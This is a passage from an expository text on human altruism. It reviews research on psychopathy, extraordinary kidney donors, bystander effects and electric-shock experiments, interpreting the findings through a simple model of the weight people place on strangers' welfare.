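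The main exception is sex. Men and women differ in many coordinated ways, but they carry almost entirely the same genes. A gene on the Y chromosome switches development between two programs. Other genetic switches are possible in principle, and so are programs that respond to a child's surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides rule out only types of people that would each need their own large set of genes.

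### What this implies about values

If concern for others depends on a complex adaptation, nearly everyone should have it, as the same-ingredients reading requires. But the argument allows quantities to vary, so it gives no reason to expect everyone to have the same λ, the weight a person puts on a stranger's welfare.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that everyone ranks outcomes the same way, either. Natural selection favours mechanisms that help an individual's own relatives, so if Anna and Ben had identical mechanisms, each would want the medicine for their own child.

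Shared mechanisms can produce lasting differences even between people with the same genes. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a mechanism may adjust to a person's long-term circumstances, such as having a large family that can help. Someone who grew up among reliable neighbours might then have a higher λ than an identical twin who did not.

It is also uncertain whether concern for strangers is an adaptation. It could be a by-product of mechanisms for looking after relatives and allies, much as the whiteness of bone is a by-product of what makes it rigid. It would then depend on mechanisms that people share, but it might vary more because selection would have done less to limit the variation.

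Tooby and Cosmides make one prediction that could prove false. They estimate that people who entirely lack a mechanism for sexual jealousy should be about as rare as people who lack a pancreas. If concern for others is a mechanism of the same kind, people without it should also be extremely rare.

### Psychopathy and how common it is

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, lack of empathy or remorse, deceitfulness, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Many people with psychopathic traits never commit a crime. The standard assessment is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor scores 20 items using an interview and case files, for a maximum of 40 points. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30.

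*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults from outside prisons and clinics. Its prevalence estimates depend heavily on who took part and how researchers measured psychopathy.

| Samples | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% |
| Assessed with the PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% |
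| Assessed with other instruments | 5.4% |
| Men | 7.9% |
| Women | 2.9% |
| General community | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Staff of certain companies and organisations | 12.9% |

Prevalence in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The instrument may not explain the whole gap between 1.2% and 5.4%, because the studies that used the PCL-R also recruited different kinds of people. When Sanz-García and colleagues accounted for both the instrument and the kind of people sampled, the instrument's effect fell just short of statistical significance.

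Even 1.2% is far more than the share of people born without a pancreas, but these figures aren't counts of people who lack concern for others. Lack of empathy is one of the checklist's 20 items and worth at most two points, so someone could in principle score 30 without it. The threshold is also a convention. Sanz-García and colleagues cite several lines of research that treat psychopathy as an extreme of normal personality, with no natural boundary.

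### Is the capacity for empathy missing or unused?

In 2013 Harma Meffert and her colleagues scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy and of a comparison group. According to Medical News Today, participants first watched clips of two hands touching in a painful, loving, rejecting or neutral way, and were told only to watch as they would a favourite film. They then watched the clips again while trying to feel what one of the actors felt. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' hands in similar ways to see how their brains responded to the real experience.

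During the first viewing, the offenders showed less activity than the comparison group in areas involved in planning movements, sensing pain and feeling emotional pain. When they tried to empathise, activity in these areas rose to the same level as in other people, according to Live Science's *Coldhearted Psychopaths Feel Empathy Too*. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, suggested that people with psychopathy have a "switch" for empathy. A later paper, *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, reports only that the instruction to empathise reduced the difference between the groups.

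Activity in these areas doesn't show what the offenders felt. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the idea that they can empathise but don't do so spontaneously "somewhat speculative", because the evidence is purely neural. Even if they did share the actor's pain, they may not have wanted it to stop. A person can imagine a sensation without that wish, which is part of empathic concern.

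Other brain scans suggest the opposite. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013), Jean Decety and colleagues asked prisoners to imagine another person in pain. Prisoners who scored higher for the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion. Deliberately imagining the other person's pain evidently did not remove the difference in this study. Results across the field are inconsistent, however. In one experiment, prisoners with higher scores had stronger responses in part of the insula to faces showing pain.

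The idea of an unused capacity fits better with tests of whether people can work out what others think or feel. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reviews studies in which people with strong psychopathic traits did about as well as others when a task explicitly asked them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when the task left that up to them. Doing well on these tasks doesn't show that someone cares about other people, since a skilled swindler can also work out what they think or feel.

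*Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits* (Mayer, Jusyte and colleagues, 2018) came closer to measuring concern. The researchers showed 44 short videos to 42 violent offenders in a German prison and 33 other men. Half the videos showed people suffering, and half showed people doing everyday things. After each video, the men divided ten units between themselves and the person in it, and they were paid real money for the units they kept. The men also played an ordinary dictator game with an imaginary partner.

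| Average gift out of 10 | Offenders | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictator game | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| After a video of everyday activity | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| After a video of suffering | 6.8 | 8.1 |

The offenders gave less in every condition, but seeing someone suffer tripled their gifts. The videos may have raised their λ, or the offenders may have thought that a person in distress would benefit more from the money, which makes giving worthwhile at a lower λ. The men had also just rated their empathy for the people in the same videos, so they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see.

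Not all violent offenders are psychopathic, and Mayer and colleagues measured psychopathy only by questionnaire. Men with higher scores gave less, especially after the videos of suffering, where the correlation was −0.38. Once the researchers accounted for these scores, the difference between offenders and other men was no longer statistically significant. A correlation of this size fits a gradual decline in concern better than a sharp divide between men with and without it.

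If people with psychopathy have a capacity for empathy that they don't use, they differ from other people in degree, since people without the disorder also avoid empathy at times. The evidence for such a capacity is reasonably good for understanding other people but weak for caring about them.

### Inherited differences

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that comes from genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much the trait depends on genes. Having two legs depends entirely on genes, as Tooby and Cosmides point out, but its heritability is zero because almost no one's genes specify another number. A universal mechanism for concern would also have a heritability of zero, even though the strength of the concern could be highly heritable.

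Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose scores on some trait correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 50%, assuming both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments.

*Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reports that studies put the heritability of psychopathy at 40% to 60%. This is only indirect evidence about the heritability of empathy, because psychopathy also includes impulsiveness, deceit and antisocial behaviour, and genes might affect these more or less strongly than they affect empathy. The estimates still make it hard to explain all differences in callousness by upbringing or circumstances, as a strict follower of Stigler and Becker might want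 to.

Upbringing still matters, and its effect can depend on a child's temperament. Ene and colleagues describe a study that followed children from infancy into adolescence. Infants with an easy temperament were the most likely to develop the emotional traits of psychopathy if their parents were insensitive to their needs, and the least likely if their parents were sensitive. A shared mechanism that adjusts to early experience could produce this pattern, although the study doesn't show that it does.

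### A strategy for cheats?

Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, proposed that natural selection keeps a small number of psychopaths in every population. Most people feel guilt, love and sympathy, which make them reliable partners and give them a good reputation. A few people without these emotions can do well by exploiting them. If cheats become too common, other people grow more wary and cheats meet each other more often, so cheating works less well.

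An invented example shows how this could lead to a stable mixture. Suppose cooperators have two children on average, and cheats have 2.1 − 5x, where x is the proportion of cheats in the population. If 1% of people are cheats, they average 2.05 children each and cheating becomes more common. If 4% are cheats, they average 1.9 and cheating becomes rarer. The proportion settles at 2%, where both groups average two children. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of a trait depends on how common it is.

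Mealey distinguished two kinds of sociopath, her general term for such people. She proposed that the inherited tendency varies continuously, but that a small, fixed percentage of people at its extreme become primary sociopaths, a distinct kind of person, in any culture. In her account, secondary sociopaths have less of the tendency and turn to cheating because of conditions early in life. Many other people, she thought, have enough of it to cheat occasionally, when it benefits them.

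The low prevalence of psychopathy and experiments in which people with psychopathic traits cooperate less and deceive others convincingly both fit Mealey's theory. But psychopathy might also be rare because it results from harmful mutations or unusually bad childhoods. Wim Crusio argued in *The sociopathy of sociobiology* (1995) that Mealey's evolutionary reasoning was flawed and that she had read too much into the genetic evidence. In a 2004 commentary, *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis*, he argued that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well.

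Ene and colleagues find better evidence of such cheats in other species. Some male bluegill sunfish grow large and invest in parenting, while smaller "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave. Comparable evidence is scarce in highly social species. In humans, many genes and childhood conditions seem to contribute to psychopathy, and the traits vary continuously. Tooby and Cosmides's argument implies that a separate, inherited strategy with many coordinated parts would have to be controlled by something more like a switch. Mealey's primary sociopaths may exist, but the findings so far can be explained without them.

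### People who give a kidney to a stranger

People who give a kidney to a stranger are at the other extreme. The United States had 258 such donations in 2017, fewer than one per million people. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a recent paper on vegetarian children, puts the total between 2001 and 2022 at about 4,000 in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom. It also notes that people who make sacrifices of this kind give varied reasons, from religious faith to the utilitarian aim of increasing everyone's welfare.

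In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, the psychologists Shawn Rhoads, Abigail Marsh and their colleagues compared 347 unusual altruists with 207 other adults. The altruists were 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 68 who had given one to a particular person, 12 liver donors, 55 bone marrow or stem cell donors, 53 humanitarian aid workers, and 27 people with medals for risking their lives to rescue someone.

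To measure generosity, the researchers asked 275 of the participants to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or relative to someone they barely recognised. Participants then chose repeatedly between keeping money and giving it up for people at different places on the list. In every group, generosity fell with social distance along the curve v = V₀/(1 + kN), where N is the person's place on the list and a higher k means a faster fall. It fell more slowly among people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, whose k was about a quarter of the comparison group's.

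If V₀ is $85 and an ordinary adult's k is 0.06, a donor with a k of 0.016 would differ from that adult as follows.

| Person on the list | Ordinary adult gives up | Kidney donor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $84 |
| 10 | $53 | $73 |
| 100 | $12 | $33 |

The two treat their closest friend almost identically, but the donor would give up nearly three times as much for person 100, a near-stranger. The donor still favours the friend. The altruists and the comparison group seem to have the same kind of partiality in different strengths, as the same-ingredients reading predicts.

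Liver donors, aid workers and people who had given a kidney to someone they specified also had a lower k than the comparison group. Rescuers and marrow donors had a lower k too, but those differences were not statistically significant. Five of the six groups scored higher than other adults on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes being unwilling to exploit people. Four scored lower on personal distress in emergencies.

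Altruists did not rate themselves as unusually empathetic. They may be modest, as their honesty-humility scores suggest, or the questionnaire may miss what sets them apart. In interviews, unusual altruists consistently say that anyone with the same information and opportunity would have done the same. Stigler and Becker might agree, but the altruists' generosity declines more slowly than other people's, which suggests that not everyone would.

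*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 58 similar adults. The donors were more concerned about harm and more in favour of helping people impartially, but they were no more willing to harm one person to help more people. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the two groups did not differ in basic values, which suggests that someone can make a very unusual sacrifice without having unusual values.

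All these studies tested people after they had acted, so donating may have changed some of their answers. Rhoads and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because altruists did not describe themselves as especially empathetic, and their scores did not match most people's picture of an altruist. Donors must also be healthy enough for surgery and know that they can donate, so many people with an equally high λ have probably never given a kidney.

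### One continuum or distinct kinds of people?

The altruists overlapped considerably with everyone else. Rhoads and colleagues trained a statistical model to distinguish altruists from other adults by their personality scores and choices, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. Given a random altruist and a random other adult, the model would pick out the altruist about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. If altruists were a distinct kind of person on these measures, the model should have done much better.

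Rhoads and colleagues favour a "caring continuum", with psychopathy at one end and extraordinary altruism at the other. Some brain research supports this. People with psychopathy often show unusual activity in the amygdala, and earlier studies linked extraordinary altruism to differences in its structure and function. Amormino and colleagues also found that kidney donors' moral judgements were generally the opposite of those seen in psychopathy.

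A single scale is probably too simple, however, and several overlapping scales fit the evidence better. Psychopathy involves impulsiveness and deceit as well as a lack of concern, and altruists differed from other people in honesty-humility and personal distress but not in the empathy they reported. Two people could put the same weight on a stranger's welfare and still differ in how readily they share feelings or how calm they are in an emergency. The types that economists found in laboratory games may also be regions on such scales, since the number of types depended partly on the researchers' choices.

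This evidence doesn't rule out a few people having no concern for others. Mayer and colleagues reported averages and correlations, so their sample could include a man who gave nothing after any of the videos. Giving nothing in one experiment could reflect distrust of the experiment or a bad mood. Only someone who refused repeatedly, whoever the victim was, would be an exception to the idea that everyone shares the same ingredients.

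## Small requests, street conflicts and hurried passers-by

Nearly everyone does small favours such as passing the salt, though few people ever donate a kidney. These favours show how people treat someone who is physically present, outside experiments in which a researcher gives them money to divide. Psychologists have also staged accidents and illnesses in front of passers-by, and found that something as minor as being late can greatly change how many people help.

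### A request every two minutes

*Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) analysed 41 hours of video of people cooking, eating, doing chores and talking. The 363 people in the recordings spoke eight languages: English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Cha'palaa (Ecuador), Siwu (Ghana) and Murrinhpatha (northern Australia).

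The researchers counted each time one adult said or did something that called for another's immediate help, such as saying "Bring me a knife" or visibly struggling to reach a light switch. If the first person had to try more than once, they counted only the final response.

There were 1,100 such requests, about one every 2.3 minutes. The average gap ranged from 74 seconds among Siwu speakers to almost four and a half minutes among Cha'palaa speakers, but the difference mainly reflected what people were doing. Requests came every 1.7 minutes when people were working on a task together and every 7.7 minutes when they were only talking. Once the researchers accounted for the activity, language made no statistically significant difference.

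| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 752 | 79% |
| Refused | 90 | 9% |
| Ignored the request | 108 | 11% |

The remaining requests had an unclear outcome or ended another way, for instance when the second person passed the job to a third.

Refusal rates did not differ significantly between languages either. Murrinhpatha speakers were more likely than average to ignore a request, perhaps to cope with persistent demands, but they too usually complied. About three-quarters of all refusals came with a reason, and only 7% were a bare "no". People hardly ever explained why they complied, but those who refused seem to have felt that they owed an explanation.

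The similarity between cultures is striking, but each language had only 6 to 19 refusals, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. A high rate of compliance may also partly reflect the good judgement of those who asked, since people tend to ask for things they expect to get.

The requests took little effort to fulfil, and the people in the videos were relatives, friends and neighbours who could expect help in return. If fetching a knife lowers one person's utility by 1 and raises the cook's by 10, anyone with a λ above 0.1 for the cook will fetch it. Someone with a λ of 0.9 for her sister and 0.4 for her neighbour would fetch it for either. This may be why Rossi and colleagues found no difference between relatives and other people, although people in most countries favour family when they divide money.

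The pattern is similar in children. *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) found that helping rates differed less between cultures when another child was clearly stuck than when that child could easily have managed alone.

### Late for a talk on the Good Samaritan

Helping a stranger is a harder test when the helper has somewhere else to be. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes such a test, based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a temple official walk past a man robbers have left half dead, and a religious outcast stops to help him.

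The participants were 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. Some were to talk about the parable, and others about jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. He was working for the researchers.

Before the students left, an assistant told each of them that they had a few minutes to spare, should go straight over, or were already late. The group sizes below follow from the published percentages.

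| Hurry | Students | Number who offered help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| High | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The difference between the hurry groups was statistically significant, and because the researchers assigned students to those groups at random, hurry probably caused it. The size of the effect is much less certain, because if two more of the late students had stopped, their rate would have been 30%. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

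In the same experiment, 10 of the 19 students preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan offered help (53%), compared with 6 of the 21 preparing to talk about the other topic (29%). Darley and Batson acknowledge that one would expect a difference in this direction if the parable had reminded students of their duty. Yet the experiment is also famous as evidence that preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan did not make students act like him, and some of them literally stepped over the man on their way to give the talk. The difference in helping was not statistically significant, but with so few students, that doesn't show that the topic had no effect. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 6-percentage-point reduction in helping to a 54-point increase.

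In interviews afterwards, almost all the late students remembered the man as possibly needing help, but many said they had not realised this as they passed him. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and they arrived anxious. The late students were also hurrying for someone else's sake, since an assistant was waiting for them. Darley and Batson conclude that conflict can explain their behaviour better than callousness.

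In the simple model, a student's decision to stop depends on what she noticed as well as on how much she cared. Suppose help would raise the man's utility by 20, and stopping would lower a late student's own utility by 3. A student who was certain that the man was ill would stop if her λ was above 0.15. If she thought there was only a one-in-five chance that he needed help, the expected benefit would be 4, and she would stop only if her λ was above 0.75. A student who walked past could therefore have cared very little about strangers, or cared a lot and misread the scene.

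### Why people help less in company

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese outside her home in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) disputes that story, but the story prompted a long series of experiments on the *bystander effect*, in which each person is less likely to help when others are present.

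In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in New York in separate rooms to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. Each student heard one, two or five other voices, all recorded. One speaker said he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. Of the students who thought only they could hear him, 85% went for help before his microphone cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

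Psychologists usually give three explanations for the bystander effect:

- Responsibility is diffused. Each person feels less of the duty to act, and less of the blame for not acting, or assumes that someone else has already gone for help.
- People read others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. As *Defending Others Online* explains, each person's inaction can reassure the rest, even if all of them are privately worried.
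- People are afraid of embarrassing themselves by overreacting in front of an audience.

The students in the intercom experiment could not see or hear how anyone else was reacting, so others' calm can't explain that result. Diffused responsibility is the most likely explanation.

None of these mechanisms requires people to care less about the victim. In an extended version of the model, a bystander helps if

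λ × p × (1 − q) × B > C

where p is the chance that the emergency is real, q is the chance that someone else will help anyway, and C includes any embarrassment. Others' calm lowers p, diffusion of responsibility can work by raising q, and an audience raises C. If B is 100, C is 4 and p is 0.8, a lone bystander helps if her λ is above 0.05. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will help, she does so only if her λ is above 0.125. A woman with a λ of 0.1 would therefore help when alone and hold back in company, although she cares equally about the victim both times.

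The bystander effect is one of the better-supported findings in social psychology. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, cites a 1981 review which found that people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups.

However, in a later meta-analysis, *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) found that the effect is weaker in dangerous situations. In one experiment described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants went to help her if they were alone, but only 6% did if another person was with them. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly, and that other bystanders can offer physical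 support.

### The victim's chances

A victim mainly needs somebody to help, and it matters much less who. If n bystanders decide independently, and each has a probability P of helping, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

Applied to the intercom experiment, the formula gives these results.

| Bystanders | Chance that each one helps before the microphone cuts out | Chance that the victim gets help |
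|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Having more potential helpers almost exactly made up for each person's reluctance, though not at first. After 45 seconds, a victim with one bystander had about a 50% chance of having been helped, while a victim with five bystanders had no chance.

The victim is better off with more bystanders if reluctance grows more slowly than the crowd. If a lone bystander has a 50% chance of helping and each of 16 bystanders has a 15% chance, the larger group raises the victim's chance of getting help from 50% to 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%. If each of the 16 had a 3% chance, the victim's chance would be only 39%. The larger group is better for the victim as long as each member's chance of helping is above about 4%.

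### What street cameras recorded

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) used surveillance footage to measure how often victims of public conflicts get help. They studied 219 conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. Bystanders counted as having intervened if they tried to calm someone with a gesture or a touch, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, or comforted or helped a victim.

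At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts. An average of about 16 bystanders were present, and nearly four of them stepped in. The rates in the three cities did not differ significantly, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1. If the odds were four to one (an 80% chance), ten more bystanders would raise them to about ten to one (91%).

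These figures don't refute the bystander effect, because Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person would have been more likely to intervene alone. Only about 23% of the bystanders intervened. If they had decided independently, the formula predicts that someone would have stepped in more than 98% of the time. The observed rate was lower, probably in part because bystanders influence one another and some conflicts had few witnesses.

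The 91% figure also depends on a generous definition of helping, since one calming gesture was enough. But the recordings had no sound, so the researchers could not count anyone who only shouted at the attacker to stop. Earlier studies of police files had found that bystanders stepped in in 11% and 74% of cases, but such files often leave out what bystanders did.

Many of the bystanders were probably not strangers to the people in the conflict. Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two original opponents as bystanders, including any friends who were out with them. *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues) found that bystanders' relationships with the people involved helped predict who intervened in violent incidents in Copenhagen. The street evidence is therefore encouraging for victims, but it is weaker evidence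 of how much people care about strangers.

### Weak values or similar reactions?

Some of the seminary students may have put little weight on the welfare of the sick man in the doorway, particularly those who recognised his need and walked on to avoid being a few minutes late. Some people conclude from experiments like these that concern for others is shallow, but that is less convincing for the students who had not yet understood what they were seeing.

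The students who never reported the seizure did not seem indifferent, either. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought the students were still trying to decide whether to help. The students may have been worried about the victim, about looking foolish or about their own guilt, so their distress doesn't prove empathic concern. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they didn't care what happened.

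Perhaps, then, people are much alike and respond in the same way to the same circumstances. This explanation would fit Stigler and Becker's view, and it is consistent with the large shifts in average behaviour. In both experiments, personality measures also failed to predict who would help. In the seminary, neither the type nor the strength of students' religious belief made a detectable difference to whether they stopped. In the intercom experiment, only one of 16 personal characteristics, the size of the student's home town, was significantly correlated with speed of response, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

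However, these studies were poorly suited to finding differences between people. With 40 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant. Each person also had only one chance to help, and a single act is an unreliable guide to character. The Zurich experiments could find stable differences partly because they tested each student many times.

People facing the same situation also behaved differently. Among the students in the intermediate hurry group, 10 stopped and 12 did not. If they had all been identical and had seen the scene in the same way, either all or none of them should have stopped. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied 93 recordings of public disputes in which 417 bystanders intervened and 636 did not. Some bystanders may have been stronger, closer to the conflict or friends of someone involved, and others may have hesitated too long.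 Without watching the same people on several occasions, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the weight they put on other people's welfare.

Circumstances may even change that weight for a time. In an experiment that Barleben and O'Mahony describe, Manchester United supporters wrote about their love of the team and then saw a jogger fall and apparently hurt himself. They were more likely to help him if he was wearing a United shirt than a plain one or a Liverpool one. Other United supporters were first asked to think of themselves as football fans in general. They helped the man in the Liverpool shirt as often as the man in the United shirt, but still rarely helped the one in the plain shirt.

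A few minutes of writing seem to have changed who counted as "one of us". This makes the same-form reading harder to test, because two people may apply the same rule but differ in whom they count as a friend or a stranger. A λ measured on one afternoon also may not be a fixed feature of the person.

People may not notice these influences on their behaviour. Students who believed others could hear the seizure said they had been aware of the other listeners, but that this had not affected what they did.

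## Another person's electric shocks: what people say and what they do

Psychologists have often used electric shocks, whose strength they can control, to show participants exactly what someone else will suffer. Participants then have much less doubt about the harm than a passer-by who may not realise that a man slumped in a doorway is ill. Even so, the experiments give conflicting impressions of how much people care. In one, most students offered to take a stranger's shocks if she seemed similar to them, but in another, every participant kept money that could have reduced a stranger's pain.

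### Taking Elaine's place

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1981 experiment in which Daniel Batson and his colleagues had students watch a young woman, Elaine, work on a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The students thought they were seeing her live on closed-circuit television, but she was an actor whom the researchers had filmed in advance. She appeared to find the shocks very uncomfortable, and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them. An assistant then suggested that the student watching might take her place.

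A student might agree because she cared about Elaine, or only because watching upset her. To separate these motives, the researchers told some students that if they declined, they would have to watch eight more rounds, and told others they could leave at once. Someone who only wanted to stop feeling upset would have less reason to volunteer if she could leave.

The researchers also varied how much empathy students were likely to feel. Each student read a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with questions such as which magazine she liked best and whether she would rather live in the country or a city. Her answers were much like the student's own in some cases and very different in others. The table shows the share of each group that agreed to take the shocks.

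| If the student declines | Elaine's answers differ | Elaine's answers are similar |
|---|---|---|
| She can leave | 18% | 91% |
| She must keep watching | 64% | 82% |

Among students who had little in common with Elaine, far fewer helped when they could leave, as if they wanted relief. Those who resembled her helped about equally often either way. Batson took this as evidence that empathy produces an ultimate desire to help, which leaving cannot satisfy. Each group had only about eleven students, but he and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments that varied escape in other ways and used a different kind of need.

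The reasoning is easier to follow if we add a term to the simple model, so that a student helps when

λB + D > C

where D is the distress that she would spare herself by helping. Suppose that C is 10, and that D is 12 if she has to keep watching but 2 if she can leave. A student with a λ of 0 then helps only when she has to watch. If λB is 15, she helps in both cases.

Critics replied that D may stay high after a student leaves. Few people would expect to forget their mother's suffering by walking out of the room, and students who felt close to Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her. If D is still 12 after leaving, even a student with a λ of 0 helps in both cases. In 2009 Stocks and his colleagues tested this explanation by varying how easily participants expected to stop thinking about the victim. Empathy was still associated with more helping when participants expected this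 to be fairly easy, which is evidence against the critics' explanation.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested in 1997 that helpers feel a sense of oneness with the victim, so that in a way they are helping themselves. They asked participants to choose a pair of overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and to say how readily they would use the word "we". Once the researchers took these answers into account, empathy no longer seemed to have an effect. Batson's team corrected flaws in the method, and the effect returned. The encyclopedia adds that such questions can't show that anyone literally mistakes another person for herself. A woman who helps someone with similar tastes is still helping someone else, unlike a woman who saves for her own old age.

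Other motives are harder to rule out. Students may have believed that God would punish them for leaving Elaine to suffer, or they may have wanted to follow a rule about helping people in need. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link between empathy and helping with 680 online participants, but that link doesn't show what the helpers ultimately wanted.

In one version of the experiment, Batson's team told students that the shocks would be the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a lot of empathy were then less likely to help if they could leave. They may have cared about the victim but cared more about avoiding severe pain themselves.

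The effect of the questionnaire is hard to reconcile with the same-form reading, on which everyone gives strangers the same weight. Elaine was a stranger in both versions, yet among participants who could leave, a few answers about magazines and places to live helped to raise the share who volunteered from 18% to 91%. A person may therefore have no single λ for strangers. The football fans' concern for a fallen jogger similarly depended on which shirt he wore.

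### Imaginary and real money

Batson's students gained only their own comfort by letting Elaine suffer. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), participants could keep money by letting another person be hurt. Twenty participants each received £20 and made 20 decisions about someone they had just met. Each time, they could spend up to £1 to weaken that person's next shock, and £1 cancelled it. They then watched the person's hand react on a screen. The other person was working for the researchers, and the videos were recordings of real shocks. At the end, a random draw would multiply the remaining money by up to ten, so a participant could leave with as much as £200.

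Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, whereas the people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of those who read the description said they would keep anything, but everyone with real money kept some. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would do less harm when the shocks and the money were real.

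Part of this gap probably comes from how the question was asked. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of their answers are almost exactly what we would see if 24 people had said they would give up all the money and two had said they would keep it. People with real money could compromise on every decision, and someone who spent 90p each time would still count as having kept some. The two groups also contained different people, so the experiment didn't compare what anyone said with what that same person did.

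FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more realistic in three steps, with new participants each time. One group read a fuller description. Another worked through all 20 decisions on a computer. A third met the other person and felt a sample shock, as in the real experiment, before making the same 20 decisions about imaginary money and shocks. Each step significantly increased the amount people kept, and the third group kept almost exactly as much, on average, as the people with real money.

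The third group had no real money to gain, so greed for it can't explain the gap. The researchers argue that a bare description leaves people to imagine the situation, and that the rule against harming others then dominates their answers. As people get more details, they argue, the money starts to matter too. If so, the first group's answers were sincere but poorly informed, and are a weak guide to how people weigh money against pain.

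The sample shock may also have changed what people thought was at stake. In the real experiment it was mild, and participants rated its pain at 3.25 out of 10 on average. Someone who has felt it may conclude that the shocks hurt less than she had imagined, which lowers B without changing λ. The ratings did not correlate significantly with the money participants kept, but a group of 20 is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

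Disbelief is a less likely explanation. The researchers left out four people who seriously doubted that the shocks were real, and the 15 who believed in them most firmly still kept £11.75. A companion study, *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, found that brain areas associated with empathic concern were active during both real and imaginary choices. This fits the idea that people who kept the money still felt something for the person they were hurting, although brain activity alone can't prove it.

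The people with real money also showed some concern for the stranger by what they did. On average they gave up £7.48, and they expected a draw that could multiply every pound they kept. If all the multipliers from one to ten were equally likely, they gave up about £41 in expected winnings to ease the stranger's pain.

### The price of a shock

FeldmanHall's experiment compared what people did with what others said they would do. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) compared how people treated a stranger with how they treated themselves. The researchers paired 160 adults anonymously and made one person in each pair the decider. Before starting, each participant felt shocks adjusted to their own pain threshold.

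Each decider then made 150 to 160 choices between two combinations of shocks and money, such as seven shocks for £10 or ten for £15. The decider always received the money, but in half the choices the shocks went to the other person. The researchers carried out one of the choices at the end and promised to keep the decisions secret. The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* gives the average prices.

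| | Own shocks | Stranger's shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent a shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add a shock | 30p | 50p |

To estimate these prices from a person's choices, the researchers fitted a model that Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, set out. The value of the more painful option is

V = (1 − h)Δm − hΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and h is the weight on pain, which can differ between one's own shocks and a stranger's. The person is indifferent when V is 0, so her price per shock is h/(1 − h). If we count money in pounds, a price of 30p means an h of about 0.23, and a price of 50p means an h of about 0.33.

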